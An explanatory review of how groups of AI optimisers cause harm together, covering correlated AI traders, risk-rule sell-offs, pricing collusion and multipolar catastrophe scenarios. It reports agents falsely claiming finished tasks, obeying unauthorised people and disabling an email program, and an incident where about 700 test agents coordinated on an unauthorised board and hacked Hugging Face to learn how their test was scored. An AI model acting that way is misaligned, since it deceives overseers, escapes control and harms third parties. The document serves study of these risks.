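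The trading records are somewhat better evidence that the pause helped. In the 23 minutes of recovery, investors who were reducing their holdings kept selling. They sold more than 110,000 contracts, which was more than they had sold during the fall, but investors who were increasing their holdings now bought as many. So the recovery came from buyers returning, as one would expect if the five-second pause gave them time to see that the contracts were cheap.

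A better selling program might have prevented the crash by slowing down as the price fell. The case shows that a program can pass every test in an ordinary market and still do great harm in one where other programs react to it. It does not prove that capable programs are dangerous, since this one was so simple.

By contrast, a test of Knight Capital's own system would have revealed the faulty installation that cost the firm about $460 million in 2012. The other traders only accepted the prices the system offered.

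### Errors that averaging can't remove

If many traders make mistakes in different directions, the mistakes mostly cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI traders' mistakes also cancel in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They divide each trader's order into two parts. The *corrective* part responds to the gap between a share's price and its value, such as buying because a share worth $120 sells for $100. The *non-corrective* part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or market gossip.

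Suppose each of *N* traders has a non-corrective part with variance s², and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ. To find the variance of the average, add the *N* individual variances to the N(N − 1) terms that come from pairs, then divide by N²:

[N · s² + N(N − 1) · ρ · s²] / N² = (1 − ρ) · s²/N + ρ · s².

The first term on the right shrinks as more traders join. The second, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, doesn't contain *N*, so adding traders doesn't reduce it. In their experiment a single language model had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

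| Number of models | Variance of the average | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

No matter how many models there are, their average is only about as steady as that of two independent models. The first few models provide almost all the benefit of having several.

### Do better models err more alike?

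To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's answers over five attempts, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models were more alike. A regression on capability and shared provider explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs when the researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 47% with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. If that is right, a bank that buys models from several providers gets less protection than it expects.

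The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could change six results. The models are also well behind the strongest of late 2026, and the two measures of capability sometimes rank them differently. In the appendix, which lists eight models rather than seven, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano has the third-highest Arena score and the second-lowest test score.

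"Error" is also too strong a word for the leftover behaviour, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge can include well-reasoned responses. If an analyst's opinion is informative, good traders should all take it into account, and that would raise the correlation.

Correlation can also rise because better models behave less randomly. In an invented example, weak models share a reaction with a variance of 0.010, and each adds its own random noise with a variance of 0.030. Their correlation is 0.010/0.040, or 0.25. Strong models have the same shared reaction but a noise variance of only 0.005, so their correlation is 0.010/0.015, or 0.67. Averaging across many models cannot reduce the variance below 0.010 for either group. A large crowd of strong models would therefore do no worse than a large crowd of weak ones, and a small crowd of strong models would do better than an equally small crowd of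 weak ones.

Greater capability makes a large crowd more dangerous only if the shared part grows. Ross and colleagues' theory accounts for this, since the floor rises only if correlation grows faster than individual variance falls. But they report a single floor for all their models, without separating weak models from strong ones, so they have good evidence that the floor exists but much less evidence that capability raises it.

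### The same traders with true and false information

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market for a single share. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through, and fell to $90 after two thirds. The AI traders received an imperfect estimate of this value and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. Net buying pushed the price up, and net selling pushed it down.

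The price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced random ones. In a market with only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scores highest of the three on both measures of capability, but it had the largest gap because it traded more cautiously in response to a gap. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but all three did better than random traders. Similar behaviour did no harm when the traders had good information, because they all pushed the price towards the true value.

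In a second experiment, every AI trader received eight market comments each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the AI traders still tracked the true value better than random traders. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of true value was 25 to 30% too high. The average gap between price and true value in that version was five to seven times as large with only AI traders in the market as with only random traders.

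With the mixed comments, every order moved the price towards its true value. With the false ones, the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable model.

The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment may mainly measure how well language models follow instructions. If a share is worth $120 and sells for $100, an agent that obeys and takes 25% off will value it at $90 and sell. In a market of such agents, the price would settle about a quarter below the true value. Sonnet's poor result also fits this explanation, since a more capable model may follow instructions better. Ross and colleagues ran each version only three times per model, with no human traders for comparison.

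Each simulated market also contained only one kind of language model. The result therefore doesn't depend on the finding that different companies' models behave alike, and the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have resisted the false story. The experiment does show that the same traders can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on whether the information they share is true. Testing them one at a time with good information would reveal only the steadying effect.

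### When risk rules sell together

In a market with only one share, any opinion that traders have in common is an opinion about the whole market, because there is nothing else to buy. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market with 20 shares and found that similar opinions mattered much less.

In the model, AI advisers manage the savings of a large number of clients. Each adviser forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk and trades. Kohli built the price movements from real returns on American shares between 1990 and 2022, and took the correlation between AI models from Ross and colleagues. When one company supplied 80% of the advisers, their views were only as varied as those of about two independent investors. Even a hundred suppliers with equal shares could not have raised that number above 3.5.

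Kohli measured how far the advisers themselves pushed the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. But the fall did not grow when more of them used the same AI model. An adviser usually buys one share by selling another, so advisers who agree move money around inside the market. The market as a whole falls when everyone sells shares for cash.

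The automatic risk checks made that happen. In the model, half the advisers reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of 15%. Both rules protect the individual client. But when many advisers follow them at once, their sales lower prices and raise volatility, which triggers more sales. If each 1% fall causes enough selling for a further fall of κ%, an initial fall of *d* grows to

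d · (1 + κ + κ² + …) = d/(1 − κ).

With κ at 0.5 the fall doubles, and with κ at 0.95 it becomes 20 times as large. At 1 it has no limit.

An AI adviser that checked risk every day and traded at once caused falls about one and a half to two times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client monthly. To a single client, the faster service would look like an improvement.

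Kohli compared several remedies, with the advisers managing 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI suppliers | No measurable change |
| Much more personal views for each client | 6% larger |
| Strong random noise in every adviser's view | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on AI trading once it reaches 20% of daily volume | 35% smaller |
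| Varied settings for the risk rules | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, cap and varied settings together | 63% smaller |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Varied settings worked best against rules that respond to volatility, because the advisers no longer sold at the same moment. For rules that respond to losses, slower trading worked best, because spreading out a large sale reduced the loss that triggered the next sale. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested the opposite pairing, so choosing a remedy by theory alone would be risky.

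Using several suppliers still protects a market from a fault in one AI model, but not from false information that reaches every model. When Kohli gave false information to a supplier with 80% of the advisers, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the supplier was one of ten equals. When all the suppliers received the same false news, the market fell by about 1.2%, whether one supplier dominated or all ten were equal.

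### How far to trust the simulation

These falls are mild, and they depend heavily on how sales affect prices. Kohli uses the square-root rule, common in research on trading, under which four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far. Each further sale therefore lowers the price less than the last, and cascades die out. When Kohli made the price move in proportion to sales and gave every adviser a risk rule, the worst falls grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the advisers' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%. Whether the square-root rule would hold in a panic, when buyers withdraw, matters more than any detail of the AI models.

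Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers added. In 2020, advisers managing 10% of the market would have deepened the fall of almost 40% by about 8.6 percentage points, or 2.5 points with the combined remedies. In the slower decline of 2008, the lowest point would have been slightly higher because the advisers sold early and began buying again before the decline ended.

Even when they managed 15% of the market, they raised everyday volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7% a year. A regulator who watched only volatility would get almost no warning.

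The advisers in this model follow fixed formulas and aren't language models. Other investors exist only as part of the price formula, so nobody can notice the forced selling and buy at low prices, as people did after the pause in 2010, or rush to sell before the advisers do. Kohli, who worked alone, acknowledges these limits and says that large-scale data on real trading by such advisers don't yet exist. The simulation gives a reason to look at risk rules as well as AI models, but its percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

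Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, built a market from decisions made by real language models. Without any attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like that of 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model removed the effect. None of the seven published trading systems whose code they inspected enforced such a limit on losses or holdings. However, Kohli's results suggest that the limit needs careful design, because one that sells everything after a loss could contribute to the next fall, while one that blocks further orders would not.

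Some evidence, however, suggests that more capable parts can make the whole safer. *Ex Machina*, a working paper on financial stability, compares two kinds of AI investor in a simulated mutual fund, where each investor's best moment to withdraw depends on when the others do. Simple programs that learned by trial and error tended to withdraw too early, which made the fund more fragile. The fund was safer with language models, which came closer to the behaviour recommended in economic theory and held more varied beliefs than Ross and colleagues' results would suggest.

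### What the Bank of England is watching

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on 30 June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). Agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress.

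Breeden argued that regulators must therefore ask whether anyone can observe and contain what firms' models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its own models well. She raised the possibility of including public goals in the models' objectives, and of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

She was warning of what could happen, and gave no example of an AI agent causing a crash. The Bank is still working out how to test for this risk. It is trying out simulations with Germany's central bank and an innovation centre run by the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that its approach was to "wait and see".

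### Six agents and twenty researchers

Outside markets, no price shows whether a group of agents is doing well, so researchers have to observe the agents' behaviour. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six AI agents for two weeks on rented virtual machines. Four used the language model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and permission to run commands, and they could talk to people and to some of the other agents in a chat service. Twenty AI researchers used the agents normally and also tried to make them misbehave.

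The researchers describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and used computing resources without limit. Several reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. One agent was told to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

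These failures matter because the underlying models are strong at isolated tasks such as programming. They occurred when a model had to work out whom to obey, what it had done and how drastic a response should be. But many involved one agent and one person, and a developer could find these by testing a single agent with strangers. By the earlier standard for excess harm, only the harm that depended on several agents counts as a danger of interaction.

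Agents also helped one another. Shapira and colleagues report one failed attempt in which agents coordinated over a suspicious request. The researchers found that the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, perhaps partly because the scheduling software was unreliable.

The study can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because it was designed to find weaknesses and a single example was enough to show that a weakness existed. It also doesn't compare weaker agents with stronger ones. The two models ran on separate chat servers with different people and tasks, so any difference between them could have had many causes.

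### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents caused real damage. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when some of them broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August OpenAI published a technical report, and so did METR, an organisation that tests AI models, after a brief independent investigation.

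METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

If METR is right, this began as a problem with a proxy objective. The score stood in for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure, and the agents focused on the score. Each agent had a reason to learn more about the score, so they shared an interest their developers had not intended. Hammond and colleagues would call the result collusion, as they do when pricing programs keep prices high.

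Greater capability probably made this group of agents more dangerous. In the experiment with two driving conventions, the models failed because they couldn't coordinate, and Hammond and colleagues expected better communication to reduce that kind of failure. The agents in this group communicated well, but they used that ability to do something nobody wanted. Less capable agents might have filled the board with confused messages and never reached Hugging Face.

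It is less clear how much the communication itself contributed. A few agents may have been willing to attempt the attack alone and the others copied them, or the attack may have been beyond any single agent. The totals can't distinguish these possibilities. It would also help to know why about 500 agents did not join. Their absence suggests that a group of agents has some resistance to a bad idea if they saw the plan and declined, but not if they never read the board.

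### Separating ability from similarity

The studies so far vary several factors at once. A better experiment would give the same task to groups of weak agents and groups of strong ones. Some groups would consist of copies of one model, and others would combine different models. In half the groups every agent would receive the same information, and in the other half each would receive its own. The researchers would also run every agent alone, so that they could subtract the harm it does by itself from the harm the group does.

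If strong agents did less harm than weak ones in every kind of group, developers could reasonably rely on progress in AI to make such systems safer. If strong agents did better alone but worse together, and the gap persisted when they came from different companies, Ross and colleagues would be right about both capability and the limits of variety. The researchers should report the risk floor separately for weak and strong models, since a higher correlation may only mean less noise. Some of the false information should contain no instructions, so that the researchers can tell whether an agent was misled or was simply obeying.

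For cases like Hugging Face, developers could repeat the same test in a sealed copy of the internet, letting the agents communicate in some runs but not in others. Ten groups of 100 agents would be more informative than one group of 1,000, because one agent's posts can influence every other agent in its group, so each group counts as a single observation.

Regulators also need real trading data from markets. Kohli proposes that firms add up their clients' trades and combine the totals without revealing any individual's trades, so that a regulator could see how much AI advisers sell at the same time. Regulators could then ask some firms to vary their risk settings a year before others and compare how the two groups sell when prices fall. The comparison would take a long time, because the worst 1% of trading days amounts to two or three a year, and several of those days usually fall in the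 same crisis.

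## How bad the outcome of interacting optimisers can be

Most of the falls in Kohli's simulated markets were a few percent, and share prices recovered from the 2010 flash crash within the day. People who call interacting optimisers catastrophic usually mean something worse, but they disagree about what. A mathematician may ask how much time drivers waste when each takes the quickest route, a regulator worries about pricing programs that stop competing, and some AI safety researchers ask whether an economy of competing machines could end with no people in it.

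The evidence for these outcomes differs as much as the outcomes do.

| Bad outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Everyone settles into a wasteful routine | Theorems |
| Behaviour never settles | Theorems about simple learning rules |
| Optimisers profit at other people's expense | Experiments, mostly in simulated markets |
| An optimiser aims at harm | One training accident, and bargaining theory |
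| Humanity loses control or dies out | Scenarios |

### A free road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer. Suppose drivers travel from a suburb to a city by two routes. The northern route starts on a narrow road that takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, and ends on a wide road that always takes one hour. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Half the drivers take each route, and every journey takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

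The city then builds a very short link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, and crossing it takes no time. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, even with every driver on it, so drivers have no reason to use a wide one. They all take the northern narrow road, the link and the southern narrow road, which takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hours. A driver who went back to an old route would also need two hours, so nobody gains by switching alone. The drivers would all save half an hour if they agreed to ignore the link.

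The **price of anarchy** is the average cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest average cost a central planner could achieve. Here it is 2/1.5, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio for a network of any size in which each road's delay is a linear function of its traffic.

José Correa, Andreas Schulz and Nicolás Stier-Moses later found a proof that takes only a few lines. Let *f* be the traffic on a road at equilibrium, *g* the traffic there under the planner's best arrangement, and c(x) = ax + b the delay, with *a* and *b* never negative. At equilibrium every driver is already on a quickest route. If the delays stayed as they are, moving the drivers to the planner's routes would therefore save nothing:

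Σ c(f) · f ≤ Σ c(f) · g.

On each road, c(f) · g equals c(g) · g + a · (f − g) · g, and (f − g) · g is never more than f²/4. The left-hand side is the total time at equilibrium, so

equilibrium time ≤ best time + ¼ · Σ a · f² ≤ best time + ¼ · equilibrium time,

and the equilibrium time can't exceed 4/3 of the best time.

If delays can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic, there is no limit to how many times longer the average journey can be when drivers choose their own routes than when a planner assigns them. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and a road that takes x^d hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it and d sets how steeply the delay rises. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the journey lasts an hour. A planner would send some drivers down the first road, and as d increases, the average journey under the best such plan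 approaches zero.

| Power *d* | Planner's best average, in hours | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 18.3 |

With *d* at 100, the second road has almost no delay until nearly everyone is on it. The ten electricity firms' grid had the same kind of limit. The reassuring figure of 4/3 applies to systems that slow down gradually, so it doesn't cover systems that work well up to a threshold and then collapse.

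Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that, as long as delays rise continuously with traffic, however steeply, the total travel time at equilibrium is no greater than the least a planner could achieve with twice as much traffic. Spare capacity throughout a network can therefore provide much of the benefit of central control, although one badly placed road can still increase delays.

### Drivers who never settle

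The price of anarchy describes drivers who have already reached an equilibrium. Drivers who learn from experience may never reach one.

Suppose two identical roads each slow down in proportion to their traffic. The equilibrium is an even split, which is also the planner's best arrangement, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. Every evening the drivers adjust their chances of taking each road according to that day's delays. If *x* is the share on the first road today, tomorrow's share is

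x · e^(−ax) / [x · e^(−ax) + (1 − x) · e^(−a(1−x))].

The number *a* measures how strongly the drivers react. More cars cause longer delays, so doubling the number of cars doubles *a*.

When *a* is 3, the traffic soon settles at an even split. Doubling the number of cars raises *a* to 6, and about 93% of the drivers then use one road one day and the other the next. Each road still carries half the traffic over a month, so an official who looked only at monthly counts would see nothing wrong, but the average journey takes 74% longer than it would with an even split.

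In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Gerasimos Palaiopanos, Ioannis Panageas and Georgios Piliouras (2017) proved that a small difference in a learning rule can determine whether learners reach an equilibrium. They compared two ways for learners to reduce the probability of choosing an option that cost them *C*. One multiplies the probability by 1 − εC, the other by (1 − ε)^C. With ε at 0.1 and a cost of 3, the multipliers are 0.70 and 0.73. The first rule always leads to an equilibrium in congestion games, but the second can produce endless cycles or chaos, even with two learners choosing between two roads.

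In **chaos**, tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range forecasts are useless. In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (2020), Thiparat Chotibut, Fryderyk Falniowski and colleagues studied a large population on two roads with linear delays. They proved that every such system has a level of traffic beyond which the equilibrium becomes unstable. If the equilibrium splits traffic unevenly between the roads, enough traffic always leads to chaos. A correct theorem about delays at equilibrium can therefore be a poor forecast of what drivers will experience.

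These results depend on learners who overreact and don't notice that they are doing so. In the example above, a driver who stayed on one road would alternate between very slow and very fast days, but would spend 42% less time travelling than the drivers who kept adjusting, so somebody would surely try it. Game theorists call this potential saving **regret**. Avrim Blum, Eyal Even-Dar and Katrina Ligett showed in 2006 that if drivers' regret shrinks towards zero, their traffic stays close to an equilibrium on most days.

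Staggered reactions also help. If only a quarter of the drivers reconsider on any one day, the traffic in the example settles even with *a* at 6. Varied risk rules similarly made Kohli's simulated market more stable. Instability is therefore a serious possibility when fast, similar programs all react at once, but it is much less likely in a mixed group.

### Pricing programs that stop competing

Wasted time on the road hurts the drivers themselves, but pricing programs can earn a lot for their owners at customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of harm collusion.

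Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the standard experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two programs in a simulated market and let each choose among 15 prices, round after round. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each kept a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation, where the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round it updated the entry it had just used:

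new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · (profit + δ · best value in the next situation).

Here *α* is the weight given to the latest experience, and *δ* is the weight given to future profit. The programs usually picked the price with the highest value but sometimes tried another at random, which they did less often over time.

Each product cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a perfect cartel about 1.92. The programs, which couldn't communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, typically learned prices that earned them 70 to 90% of the extra profit a cartel would make. The figure was 85% in the standard version, but fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

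High prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to their old prices over the next several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep their members from lowering prices.

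Under the study's assumptions about demand, customers facing a perfect cartel would lose about 54% of what they gain when sellers compete. The sellers would keep more than half of that as profit, so the combined gain of buyers and sellers would fall by only about 14%. Collusion mostly moves money from customers to sellers. That can be a grave injustice if the product is insulin, but the loss is limited because customers can always refuse to buy.

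The main objection is that the programs learn very slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds, during which costs and demand never changed. The design of the program matters too. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when programs also learned what the prices they hadn't chosen would have earned.

Language models weaken the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 models set prices in a similar market over runs of 300 rounds. Each round, every model received past prices and profits and its own notes, then set a price. The instructions did not mention collusion, but prices rose well above the competitive level. The increase was larger when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability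 than when they included a statement that lower prices usually sell more. A seller could therefore contribute to collusion with an instruction that looks harmless to both the seller and a regulator.

GPT-4's training data presumably included a lot about price wars, so these models didn't have to learn the strategy from scratch. That makes the experiment less informative about learning, but customers would pay the same prices however the models learned the strategy.

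Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found similar evidence in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and they couldn't tell from the higher margins what the programs had learned. But if the software had simply made stations more efficient, it should also have helped a station whose rival didn't have it, so reduced competition is the more natural explanation.

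### Speculators who inflate a bubble together

Programs can also profit at someone's expense in financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who have private information about an asset's value. A speculator who trades heavily on good news pushes the price up, which reveals the news and reduces the others' profit. If they all traded less heavily, they would earn more, as a cartel would.

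Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes Q-learning programs that replaced the speculators. The programs earned more than competing speculators would when random trading moved prices either very little or a great deal, but not in between. When it moved prices very little, the programs learned to treat a price beyond a certain threshold as a sign that one of them had traded too heavily, and to punish this by trading aggressively themselves. Dou and colleagues call this behaviour "artificial intelligence".

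They call the pattern in noisy markets "artificial stupidity", because the programs stopped trading aggressively after some bad luck. In an invented example, a program correctly values aggressive orders at 5 and cautious ones at 4, but each aggressive order either gains 55 or loses 45. If *α* is 0.1 and the program ignores future profit, one loss cuts the estimate for aggressive orders to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−45) = 0. The program now chooses cautious orders, and once it has stopped experimenting, it places no more aggressive orders that could correct the estimate. Further trades would have corrected an estimate that was too high. If every speculator makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and all profit.

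Both mechanisms make prices less informative and make it harder for other investors to trade without moving the price, so customers would notice no difference between them. The second is difficult for regulators because it involves no punishment strategy for them to detect. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) also points out that the second mechanism persists in efficient markets, where the first breaks down.

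A second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gave the programs the ability to plan and added investors who buy because the price has just risen and sell because it has just fallen. After good news, the planning programs bought together and pushed the price above the asset's true value. The trend-followers then bought, and the planning programs sold to them as the price fell. Goldstein calls the end of the episode a crash-like reversal.

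Coordinating a bubble is harder than coordinating a high price in a shop. Once the bubble is large, every speculator wants to sell before the others do. If one of them breaks from the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing it. The programs still found strategies that overcame both problems, without communicating.

Bubbles of this kind can also form without AI. According to *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues had already shown that rational speculators may amplify the swings that trend-followers cause. Dou and Goldstein add that several learning programs can arrive at such a scheme together without leaving messages for an investigator to find. Goldstein argues that regulators, who have traditionally wanted evidence of communication or intent before they act, may need a different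 standard for programs.

He also argues that the results should carry over to real markets, because a program can't detect whether it is in a laboratory. That applies to the speculators, but the other traders in the simulation are formulas. Real trend-followers who lost money in every bubble would eventually change their strategy or run out of funds, and rival speculators might bet against the scheme. The experiments are good evidence that such coordination is possible. The damage it could do depends on how much money trend-followers invest, and the bubbles were most destabilising when trend-following was strong.

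### A reversed sign

All the optimisers described so far did harm as a side effect, but deliberate harm can be worse. Suppose a machine can choose among 1,000 outcomes, whose values to people are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome it picks is worth 0 on average if its objective is unrelated to what people want, and −0.998 on average if it pursues the exact opposite. Marklund and colleagues' agent, which has an arbitrary objective, doesn't seek out the worst outcome. Finding the worst outcome takes as much knowledge of what people want as finding the best.

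*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a small example that they produced by accident. They were training a language model to write text that human raters would like, but a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model towards the lowest ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only text of that kind.

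A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also affected the penalty for straying from ordinary language in a way that kept the text fluent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

The accident harmed nobody and was easy to fix. It matters because the model could not have targeted bad text so accurately without the raters' feedback on what was bad. Developers who teach a powerful system in detail what people value also give it, or anyone who takes control of it, a detailed description of what would hurt people.

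### Threats and decoy goals

A bargainer may want the same description, because an agent that is indifferent to somebody else's objective gains nothing by harming it unless the agent can demand something in return for not doing so. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats threats between advanced AI systems as one way capable agents could cause enormous losses.

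Suppose an extortionist demands 30 from a victim and threatens to cause damage that the victim values at 60. Causing it would cost the extortionist 5. If the victim believes the threat is real with probability *p*, paying is the cheaper choice when

p · 60 > 30,

that is, when *p* is above one half. A payment of 30 moves wealth from one party to the other and destroys nothing. If the extortionist carries out the threat, 65 is lost and nobody gains.

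Rational agents sometimes reach this point even though both would prefer almost any deal. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Clifton applies similar reasoning to AI. The victim can't easily tell a serious extortionist from a bluffer, because both have reason to sound serious. A victim who thinks that 60% of extortionists are bluffing will refuse, and will sometimes be wrong. The extortionist may then carry out the threat even though doing so harms it too, either to make the next victim give in or because it has irrevocably committed itself. Two agents might also commit to incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done.

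Machines could make the outcome of extortion better or worse. If an agent could prove what its program will do, the other side would know whether it was bluffing. A victim could then pay when the threat was real, or a would-be extortionist could see that the victim never pays. But the same ability would also make it easier for an agent to commit first and leave the other side to adapt.

One proposed safeguard is a **surrogate goal**, which Tobias Baumann set out in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats*. The designers give an AI system an extra goal that nobody cares about, such as keeping a particular string of digits off a public website. The system treats publication as a loss of 60, the same as the damage people fear. An extortionist can then threaten to publish the string instead of threatening to hurt people. The system pays or refuses exactly as often as before, but if the extortionist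 carries out the threat, the only result is that the digits appear on a website.

The decoy works only if the extortionist is at least as willing to threaten it as the real thing. The extortionist may suspect that the system is only pretending to care about the decoy, in which case the original threat works better. The system must not neglect its proper work to protect the decoy, and its owners must resist telling it to ignore a demand that seems silly. The decoy also does not reduce the payments, and harmless threats that are easy to make might become more common. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since proved, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, that some agreements of this type leave every party at least as well off, given assumptions about how their representatives will play.

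Kidnapping and ransomware show that people profit from making threats and sometimes carry them out. There is no comparable evidence of how often advanced AI systems would threaten each other, so the case for worrying rests on how large the losses could be.

### Extinction with no single culprit

Extortion is deliberate, but interacting optimisers can also cause a catastrophe that none of them intends. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no one person, company or machine is chiefly responsible. The main story goes roughly as follows.

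1. Competing technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and begin to fall behind, so the rest automate too.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with one another. Together they form a "production web" that could keep running without anyone outside it.
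4. They sell people a wealth of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what they are doing, and nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
5. People finally recognise that the companies are not acting in humanity's long-term interest. By then everyone depends on them, and their facilities are too well defended to shut down.
6. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

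Critch then changes the details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. A faster version begins with software agents that trade in a digital currency, and within about two years they are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever produces fastest, whichever company or machine takes each step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one AI system would therefore not prevent the outcome.

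Critch also applies the idea to war. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and both promise total retaliation. If each system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of at least one false alarm within 50 years is about 10%. Better detectors would reduce that chance, but a false alarm is so deadly only because both countries have chosen to deter each other with threats. In one version, people make the final decision, but this doesn't prevent the catastrophe because they have orders to retaliate.

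### Would obedient machines let it happen?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the main story sounds like an ordinary failure to give AI systems the right goals. He asked why a company would come to value production above everything else if its AI really served its shareholders. He argued that competition explains why companies produce and invest a great deal, but not what happens to the proceeds. An AI chief executive that cared about its shareholders, he said, would warn the board and work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to secure electricity.

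Critch answered that no system serves its owners perfectly. In his account, the AI consults the board at first, but the board finds that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to stop asking. Every other board does the same, though each wishes the others would slow down. The AI obeys its instructions throughout, but the companies fail to agree to slow down together.

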